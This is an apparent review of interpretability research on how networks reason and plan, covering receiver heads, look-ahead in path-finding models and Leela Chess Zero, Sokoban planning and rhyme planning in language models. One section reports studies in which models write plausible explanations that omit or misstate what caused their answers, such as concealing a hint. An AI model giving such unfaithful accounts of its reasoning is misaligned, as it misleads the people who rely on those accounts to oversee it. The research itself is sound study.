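Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing other heads from the same layers, but only when the researchers removed many of them. The intact model solved 64 per cent of a set of problems. It solved 28 per cent without 512 receiver heads, which were over a quarter of all its heads, and 37 per cent when the researchers removed other heads instead. Removing 128 heads of either kind had no clear effect. The function of receiver heads is therefore either widely shared or only partly specific to them.

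To test links between individual sentences, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this showed a link between the decision to recheck the answer of 20 and the later explanation of why it was wrong. Blocking attention, like zeroing a head's output, may disturb the model in other ways.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver heads to pick out influential sentences in the output of a 7-billion-parameter model, and separately classifies what each sentence does. With a correlation as weak as 0.22, the selected sentences are only candidates for causal tests.

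### Answers that do not depend on the steps

If the written text were the whole of the reasoning, it would mention whatever determined the answer, and changing a step would change what follows. Pan and colleagues review studies from 2023 to 2025 in which neither was reliably true:

- Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could change a model's answer. The model then wrote a plausible explanation that did not mention the order.
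- Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint. Models often invented a derivation that led to it, without acknowledging the hint.
- Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) described silent corrections, in which a model makes a mistake in its text and goes on as if it had written the right step.
- Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama 2 model worked towards an answer directly from the question while also following its written steps.

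The first two results show that a chain of thought can omit a cause of the answer, but the steps it does contain may still have influenced that answer. A silent correction is more direct evidence that the model did not use the written step, because the text that follows does not build on the mistake.

Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that models could solve some complex problems after writing only dots instead of meaningful steps. Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens provide computational depth regardless of their content. But dots, like the filler numbers in Greenblatt's two-hop test, add only parallel computation, whereas a written intermediate result lengthens the chain of dependent steps.

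Evidence that a head reads a written step does not show that the answer depends on that step. In the parity circuit, the head reads the step and the answer does depend on it. Changing the second written digit from 1 to 0 would change the remaining digits from 0, 1 to 1, 0, because the circuit passes on the running parity only through the written digits. A large model can instead recompute the result from the question, so one of its heads may attend strongly to a step that has little effect on the answer.

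A head that attends to a written step may also be using information stored at that position other than the words themselves, like the head that picked up "Zambia" from the word "a". Blocking attention to a sentence removes both, so editing the words is a better test of whether their content matters. If the answer changes to match the edit, patching can then show which heads carried the change.

Training models to write more faithful explanations has proved difficult. Pan and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues (2024) penalised inconsistent explanations during training, but on complex tasks the models still reverted to plausible explanations that did not reflect what caused the answer.

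### Tasks that need the written steps

A model that can answer in one pass may write an explanation that plays no part in producing its answer. But if a task needs more dependent steps than one pass can perform, and the model succeeds only by writing, some of the computation must go through the text. The theorems about dependent steps imply that such tasks exist, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

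In experiments by Cabannes and colleagues, two-layer models that wrote out each intermediate state did clearly better than those that had to give the final result at once. At each step, the task was to multiply the current state by the next number in a sequence, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 11. The order of the numbers matters, so adding them up does not work.

Qwen3-8B allows a similar comparison in a full-sized language model, because users can turn its long chain of thought on or off. Park and colleagues measured its accuracy, in per cent, on several tests:

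| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.1 | 44.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 93.8 | 81.4 |

With thinking off, the model can still write a short solution, so the table compares long and short written reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only with thinking on, and the circuit with thinking off contained more heads. The gain on AIME therefore comes from running much the same network over a longer text that it wrote itself, and we don't need a special set of reasoning heads to explain it.

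The benefit of written steps depends on the task. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues (2025), which found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much smaller or even negative effects elsewhere. So if a model depends on its written steps to solve a competition problem, that is no reason to trust its explanation of a simple factual answer. Even in the competition problem, some sentences may contain results that the model needs while others have no effect, so researchers have to test each sentence.

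## Search and look-ahead inside a network

Researchers can read and edit the steps of a model that writes out its reasoning, but when a network considers future states within a single pass, they have to find those states among its internal vectors. They have made the most progress with mazes and board games, because they can work out the right continuation and know in advance what the network ought to represent.

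Look-ahead means representing a future step and using it to choose the present one, while search also compares alternatives. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: a network must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

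### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer, with six layers of one attention head each, to find paths in trees. Each prompt listed the links of a random tree with 16 points, then gave the goal, which was at the end of a branch, and finally the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal, one point at a time. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

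At a fork, the model has to determine which branch leads to the goal before it writes the next point. For example, if the path to the goal is 7 → 3 → 9 → 14 → 6, the model at 7 has to choose between 3 and 12. It does this by working backwards from the goal, a method called backward chaining. This is easier than trying each branch because every point in a tree has only one parent.

| Layer | Link that the head finds | Points stored at the last position |
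|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 6 (the goal) |
| 2 | 14 → 6 | 6, 14 |
| 3 | 9 → 14 | 6, 14, 9 |
| 4 | 3 → 9 | 6, 14, 9, 3 |

The first layer copies the goal to the last position. It also copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so that the position of "6" stores "14" as well. In each later layer, the head finds the link that ends at the point most recently added to the chain and copies the start of that link. Once the chain reaches 3, which is directly below 7, the model outputs "3" and repeats the process from there.

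Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction head" for an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token before it. An induction head instead retrieves the token after the earlier copy.

If the head in layer 3 supplies only the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same point there. The researchers swapped each head's outputs between such trees, and the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five links. Unlike ablation, which tests only whether a head's output matters, this method tests what the output contains.

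A six-layer model can climb at most five links this way, because the first layer is used for preparation. For longer paths, the model builds several chains at once. It uses spare positions, which hold nothing useful, such as commas, to climb from other points in the tree. If the last position holds B → C → G and a spare position holds A → E → B, the model can join them into A → E → B → C → G. Replacing the contents of the spare positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links and little effect at five, but a larger effect on longer paths.

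The last two heads also use a rule of thumb, favouring points directly below the current one that have further points below them, because a distant goal cannot lie beyond a dead end. The model therefore follows an exact procedure on short paths and partly guesses on long ones.

On short paths, the model meets the three conditions for reasoning, because it computes intermediate results, its answers depend on them, and it succeeds on new trees. But it hardly searches, since only one path leads from any point in a tree up to the root. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the links in a convenient order, from the ends of the branches to the root.

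### Graphs that are harder to learn

In other graphs, a point can have several parents, so even working backwards involves choices. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to give the next step towards a goal in such graphs, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the training examples. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A model trained on these was right 93 per cent of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but 26 per cent at five. A model trained on an even mix of distances up to 20 was at least 96 per cent accurate at every distance.

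At the position of each point, the successful model stored the set of points reachable from there. Each layer merged these sets instead of following just one link, so the sets can double in size at every layer, much as jumps do in pointer doubling. Saparov and colleagues identified this algorithm in at least 92 per cent of the examples they analysed at each distance, and in at most 5 per cent for an untrained network.

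With the model's size fixed, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and almost none did on the largest graphs, which had up to 50 points. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60 million made no clear difference to how much training a model needed. Models still struggled on larger graphs when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then backs up, even though this required only a few layers.

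A model with 60 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested much larger ones in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used star-shaped graphs, which have several branches of equal length extending from a starting point. Without writing any steps, the model had to name the first point on the branch that ends at the target. They trained each model on problems of a single depth and gave it feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

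An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to look up to three steps ahead, while fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in its prompt. Looped models such as GPT-6 Astra came later and may do better.

Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never beat random guessing, but some models trained on five-step problems did beat it at those depths. Language models could therefore carry out deeper look-ahead than they could learn from final answers alone. Saparov and colleagues' mix of short and long problems probably helped because a model could learn the short ones first and then repeat the same operation.

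Models that learned to write out the route back from the target solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. Writing out the steps probably helped more here than in Saparov and colleagues' experiments because the route back from the target of a star graph never forks.

Theory also suggests that the main obstacle is learning. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough for a transformer to write out a depth-first search efficiently. A single layer would have to be far wider on graphs with many links. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can also look ahead before each written step by

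1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. They also proved that a simplified two-layer model learns depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and applies it to new graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for learning from rewards, in which training on trees one and two levels deep is enough for a model to succeed on much deeper ones.

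### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers designed the path-finding tasks to be solved by search. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, lets them test a network built for another purpose. The engine combines a neural network with a conventional search program that tries out moves. Interpretability researchers study the network without the search program. The network alone suggests a move after a single forward pass, and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

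The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, a design that *Chessformer* (2026) describes. It has no causal mask, so any square can attend to any other. It scores each possible move using the final vectors of the piece's starting and destination squares. Researchers can therefore look for information about a move at those two squares.

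Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

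To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would involve more than simple rules of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's internal state at a time with its state from the altered position.

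In the tenth layer, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the next most influential square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50 per cent to 37 per cent. In later layers, the important information was at the first move's landing square (g6 in the example).

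One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, accounts for part of this shift. It often attends from the first move's landing square to the third move's, and so carries information about a later move to the square of an earlier one. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

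Other heads seem to compute the effect of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they would block the rook heads' attention to h4 from every square except the one where the rook starts. The network could still represent the rook's move, but not its effect on the black king. In 60 per cent of the longer puzzles, this kind of intervention lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for a different kind of piece had little effect.

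Given the first move's landing square, a probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. The puzzles all have a single best line that Leela finds, so the figure does not apply to chess positions in general. The causal effects were also weaker when Black's reply did not capture the piece that had just moved.

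Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they showed look-ahead but did not test for search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines and to alternative lines. Patching showed that the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though better than probes on an untrained network. The same head in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third, mainly in lines that ended in checkmate. Another head in that layer was more active in long lines that did not end in checkmate.

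To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to play the first move of line A, as one would expect if the network compares where the two lines lead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down both the attention and MLP layers of Leela into simpler parts and also reports signs that it considers several things in parallel.

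Cruz cautions that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 responds to certain patterns of captures, wherever they occur in the line. It matters less in other puzzles, and for some kinds of puzzle no single head has a strong effect. Leela might have learned many tactical patterns, each involving two or three squares, instead of one procedure for simulating moves. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly changed rules, where familiar patterns would no longer fit.

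### Correct moves that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether Leela plays the moves that its look-ahead supports. They adapted the logit lens to read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. Leela solved another 23,601 puzzles selected by the same criteria.

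Most of the forgotten solutions are aggressive. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, the winning line requires a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Almost half of the lines end in checkmate. Once the earlier moves of a solution have been played, the network gives each later move a probability above 50 per cent.

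Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the middle layers found these moves by luck or simple rules rather than by look-ahead. They repeated the main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's landing square was unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one puzzle, the correct move had a final probability of only 5.8 per cent. Setting the attention weight between the first and third moves' landing squares to zero, in the same head as before, reduced that probability to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead still supported the correct move, but other parts of the network outweighed it.

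Leela still had the right answer to 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles after its last attention layer. The final MLP layer then changed those answers, so a researcher who studied only the attention heads would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the correct move. However, the MLP layer uses the output of earlier layers, so attention may have supplied some of the information behind the change.

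Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the override. They scored the moves favoured at each layer with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety, taken from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to safety.

They then added a vector to the network's internal state just before the last layer, chosen to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors helped much less, so the vector's direction mattered.

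The result supports the explanation but does not show that the vector simply removed the override. With the vector, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that it had not previously solved at any layer, so there was no correct answer to restore. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network bolder would raise its score even without an override. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements its preference for safety.

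That preference is probably useful in ordinary games. The last layer makes Leela fail these puzzles, but it also makes Leela a much stronger player overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, about 600 points above the version without its last layer.

The network's training targets do not seem to favour the wrong answers. Leela learns to imitate the moves that the full engine chooses after searching. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. They conclude that the network learned a preference that suits most positions and wrongly applied it to these puzzles.

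Finding an algorithm in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. Researchers also have to find out what else affects the output, and which influence determines it when they conflict. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, because the network may have computed the right answer and then overridden it.

### Planning without attention in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A network called DRC, which has no attention mechanism, plays the game well. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each move, and it updates its memory of each square using that square and its neighbours. It learned from rewards alone, without an explicit model of how the game works.

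Bush and colleagues tested this network against their three conditions. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network's plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving. The evidence that it evaluates plans is mainly examples in which it planned a route that would not work and then replaced it.

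To test whether the plans guide the network's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They changed the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. When they made this change in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases where the route was for the player and 80.6 per cent where it was for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

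In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute, and that training rewards this behaviour.

A later paper explains how the network builds its plans. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, parts of its memory act as maps of the grid, each for one direction of movement. A high value on the "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. Suppose a target lies two squares down and two squares right of a box. The network constructs a route as follows:

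1. It marks the first squares next to the box and next to the target.
2. Learned connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks forwards from the box and backwards from the target, one or more squares at a time.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If both "down, then right" and "right, then down" work, the two routes suppress each other at the box's square until the slightly stronger one wins.

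When the researchers cut the connections behind the last step, both routes stayed active. This is more direct evidence of a choice between alternatives than anyone has reported for Leela. Erasing what the network remembered from earlier steps in 59 of these maps lowered the share of levels it solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing 37 other parts of its memory lowered that share by 10.5 per cent. Strengthening the connections that extend routes let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids.

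The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. Its evidence is that targets and obstacles raise or lower the value of routes, and that these values determine the network's actions. The network's standard for judging routes also differs slightly from its training reward, because the reward deducts 0.1 points for every step while the maps do not record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

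It is reasonable to call the network goal-directed in this one game, whether a goal is defined as an internal cause or as correction through feedback. The network represents an outcome, changing the planned route changes its actions, and each move changes its next input. But the targets are visible on the board, so the experiments do not show that the network would pursue a hidden outcome or keep the same goal in a different environment.

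Search does not need attention, but attention can connect distant squares faster. A head in Leela can carry information from h4 to g6 in one layer, whereas the Sokoban network has to pass information from square to square, which may be why extra time helps the network.

Look-ahead is also weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. The tree-searching transformer gets its goal as a token in the prompt, and its only feedback loop is reading its own output. Leela has a second output, which predicts who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, that output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chooses. Predicting that Leela will play the move it rates most likely to win would therefore fail on nearly all of these puzzles.

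## Planning a later word before writing it

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could find a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a word such as "rabbit" early and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one the model used, as they did for future moves in chess.

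### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

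For example, a model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". "An" fits only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant".

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" fails the second condition. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't help produce that word.

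Predicting a model's future word with a probe establishes neither condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its next several tokens, although counting this way takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, in which models continued a children's story by introducing an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the state at that position, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, the new animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. The sentences did not prepare for a particular animal either, since many animals could be "small" and "curious".

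### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the line-break token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line.

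The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by activating features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. The representation therefore met both conditions.

The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, and the earlier words in the line often led up to it naturally. One poem about books described shelves as "vibrant and green". The experiment shows that the model can write towards a word placed in its internal state, but not how often it plans a word without such an injection. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model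 does not always plan.

The model's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on it. Other researchers have instead looked for similar planning in open models, starting with sentences simpler than poetry.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" for more than 80 per cent of the words that need it. In this model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an".

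Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Where models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five often corrected the mistake, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Changing random features did not have this effect. When the right answer was "a", neither zeroing nor multiplying the planned word's features made much difference, probably because "a" is the default.

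Most of the "accountant" features' effect on the score of "an" must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". When the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation works less well for a second task with similar results, in which models completed "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The small models could do the subtraction but wrote "are 1 dog", so they lacked the planning. The ability did not carry over to Spanish, where the noun determines whether "el" or "la" comes first. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, and few features for the planned noun were active.

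Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state. To steer an answer from "an eye" to "a heart", they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for "heart" questions − average state for "eye" questions)

If the average states were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be 1.5 × (2, −1) = (3, −1.5). The researchers added it at a single token near the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. Steering changed the noun less reliably.

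One experiment on Gemma-3-27B suggests that the vector can change a later word directly, not only by changing the article or verb before it. The prompt said that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the answer should begin "Now there are 3". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When they instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never answered "1", so the vector must have affected the number as well as the verb. This example was unusually successful, and across the whole test steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of cases.

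### Rhymes in open models

Preparing for a rhyme can involve most of a line, so it takes more than choosing the right article. The largest Qwen3 model in which Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits had 14 billion parameters and rhymed about 60 per cent of 985 couplets. It seemed to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the position caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. After a line ending in "stayed", for example, they retrieved "-ayed", and the model wrote "laid". When the researchers redirected the attention of the five most relevant heads, the model rhymed much less often.

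The researchers next suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, and had the steered model finish both. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in each, so although steering had changed the earlier words in the line, those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

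The larger models showed some planning over short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer models that were continuing simple stories, but even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and led up to it.

Maar and colleagues also found backward planning. They steered models between ten groups of rhymes by changing the model's internal state at the last word of the first line, or at the line break. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

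They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model, without steering, to supply the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models supplied a word with the new rhyme about as often.

When testing for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so the rhyme signal could have overridden small differences between the lines. Maar and colleagues removed every clue except the line itself, which makes their test more sensitive to weak preparation. But subject matter could also affect their result. A first line about darkness may lead to a second line about darkness, which would make "night" likely even if the model had not prepared a rhyme.

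### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what models encode at the line break with what they use. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the break predicted it much better.

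This information was also more concentrated at the line break in larger models. In the smallest Gemma-3 model, a probe at the line break was 11 percentage points more accurate than one at the next token, and in the largest it was 38 points more accurate. The difference was also clear in the biggest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in models from those families with up to 8 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui then patched in states from a couplet with a different rhyme. In one case, they replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear", and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often such patches produced the new rhyme when applied to every layer at one position.

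| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected up to 63 per cent of rhymes, with a margin of error from 48 to 78 per cent. Patching the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. By then the model had moved the information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

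Attention heads carry the rhyme information from the last word of the line to the line break. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to that word, and three heads placed at least 95 per cent of their attention on it. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46 per cent of rhymes.

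Ma and Rui then used path patching to change only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break. This redirected 57 per cent of rhymes, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole state at the best layer:

57 / 63 = 90%

Neither random sets of heads nor the MLP layers at the line break redirected any. The 90 per cent figure is imprecise because the test used only five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples each. Adding more heads did not help, and patching 15 lowered the rate to 32 per cent.

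### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, whereas Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. Their measurements conflict much less than these conclusions do. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B.

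The choice of position matters because the state at "fright" has to contain the word's sound. Replacing that state in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model were improvising. An effect at the last word therefore shows that the model uses the word, but not that it plans ahead. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own and the model must have put the rhyme there.

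A model can plan without storing anything at the line break. It could read "fright" again at every step and choose each word to suit the rhyme, which would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The low scores of Qwen3 and Llama-3 therefore rule out storage at the line break, but not planning. Ma and Rui also did not measure whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme. For Gemma-3-27B, the evidence of preparation comes from Maar and colleagues.

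Even Gemma-3-27B still prepared its rhymes and rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the line break, or to the last word before it. Blocking both ruined its rhymes. The model therefore normally gets information about the rhyme through the line break, but it can also get it directly from the last word.

The studies also differ in what they count as planned. Anthropic's researchers found features for particular words, while most experiments on open models changed only the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme sounds could achieve. These models may plan a rhyme sound well before they choose a particular word.

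An intervention that affects only the next token can be mistaken for evidence of a plan. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported replicating Anthropic's result in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the basis that steering worked at only one position. But in those prompts, that position was the last token before the rhyming word, where the intervention can affect the word directly. A note added to the paper in July 2026 withdrew the claim that this position matched the one in Anthropic's experiment.

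Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then tested the line break properly, before any of the next line was written. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, injecting a feature for "around" made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not redirect the rhyme. The features were selected for promoting a particular word, so they may have been the wrong kind for changing a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced the entire state at the line break with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyming word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

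This is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B does not store its rhyme at the line break. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has identified what in the models' design or training causes this difference.

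### A planned word as a goal

If a goal is an internal representation of an outcome that causes a system's actions, the "rabbit" features qualify. They represent how the line should end, and changing them changes both the ending and the words that lead to it. The representation of the rhyme sound in Gemma-3-27B also qualifies, though the evidence is less detailed. These goals last for one line and come from a request for a couplet, so they provide little evidence about whether a model has aims that extend beyond the text.

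The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the same time, and suppressing one made the model more likely to use the other. This also does not establish search, because the experiments did not show the model predicting what kind of line each word would require and choosing between them on that basis.

Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing for correction through feedback by giving models the wrong article, such as "a" before "accountant". The best models still wrote the expected noun next in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases. However, a model pursuing the word could also have written "a qualified accountant", which would have counted as a failure.

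Jacopin's experiment provides a better test, although it had another purpose. It disturbed lines by forcing them to begin with "around". Gemma-2-2B still reached the rhyme the poem required in 26 per cent of these lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", compared with 31 per cent of undisturbed lines. Yet this model showed no sign of a plan at the line break. It may have retrieved the rhyme from the earlier text near the end of the line, as Qwen3 does.

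The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry the rhyme sound to where the model will use it, but there is no evidence that they choose it. The prompt had already set that sound by ending its first line with "fright". Changing that word changed the sound the heads carried, but the experiments do not show the heads comparing "night" with "light" or deciding how to lead up to either.

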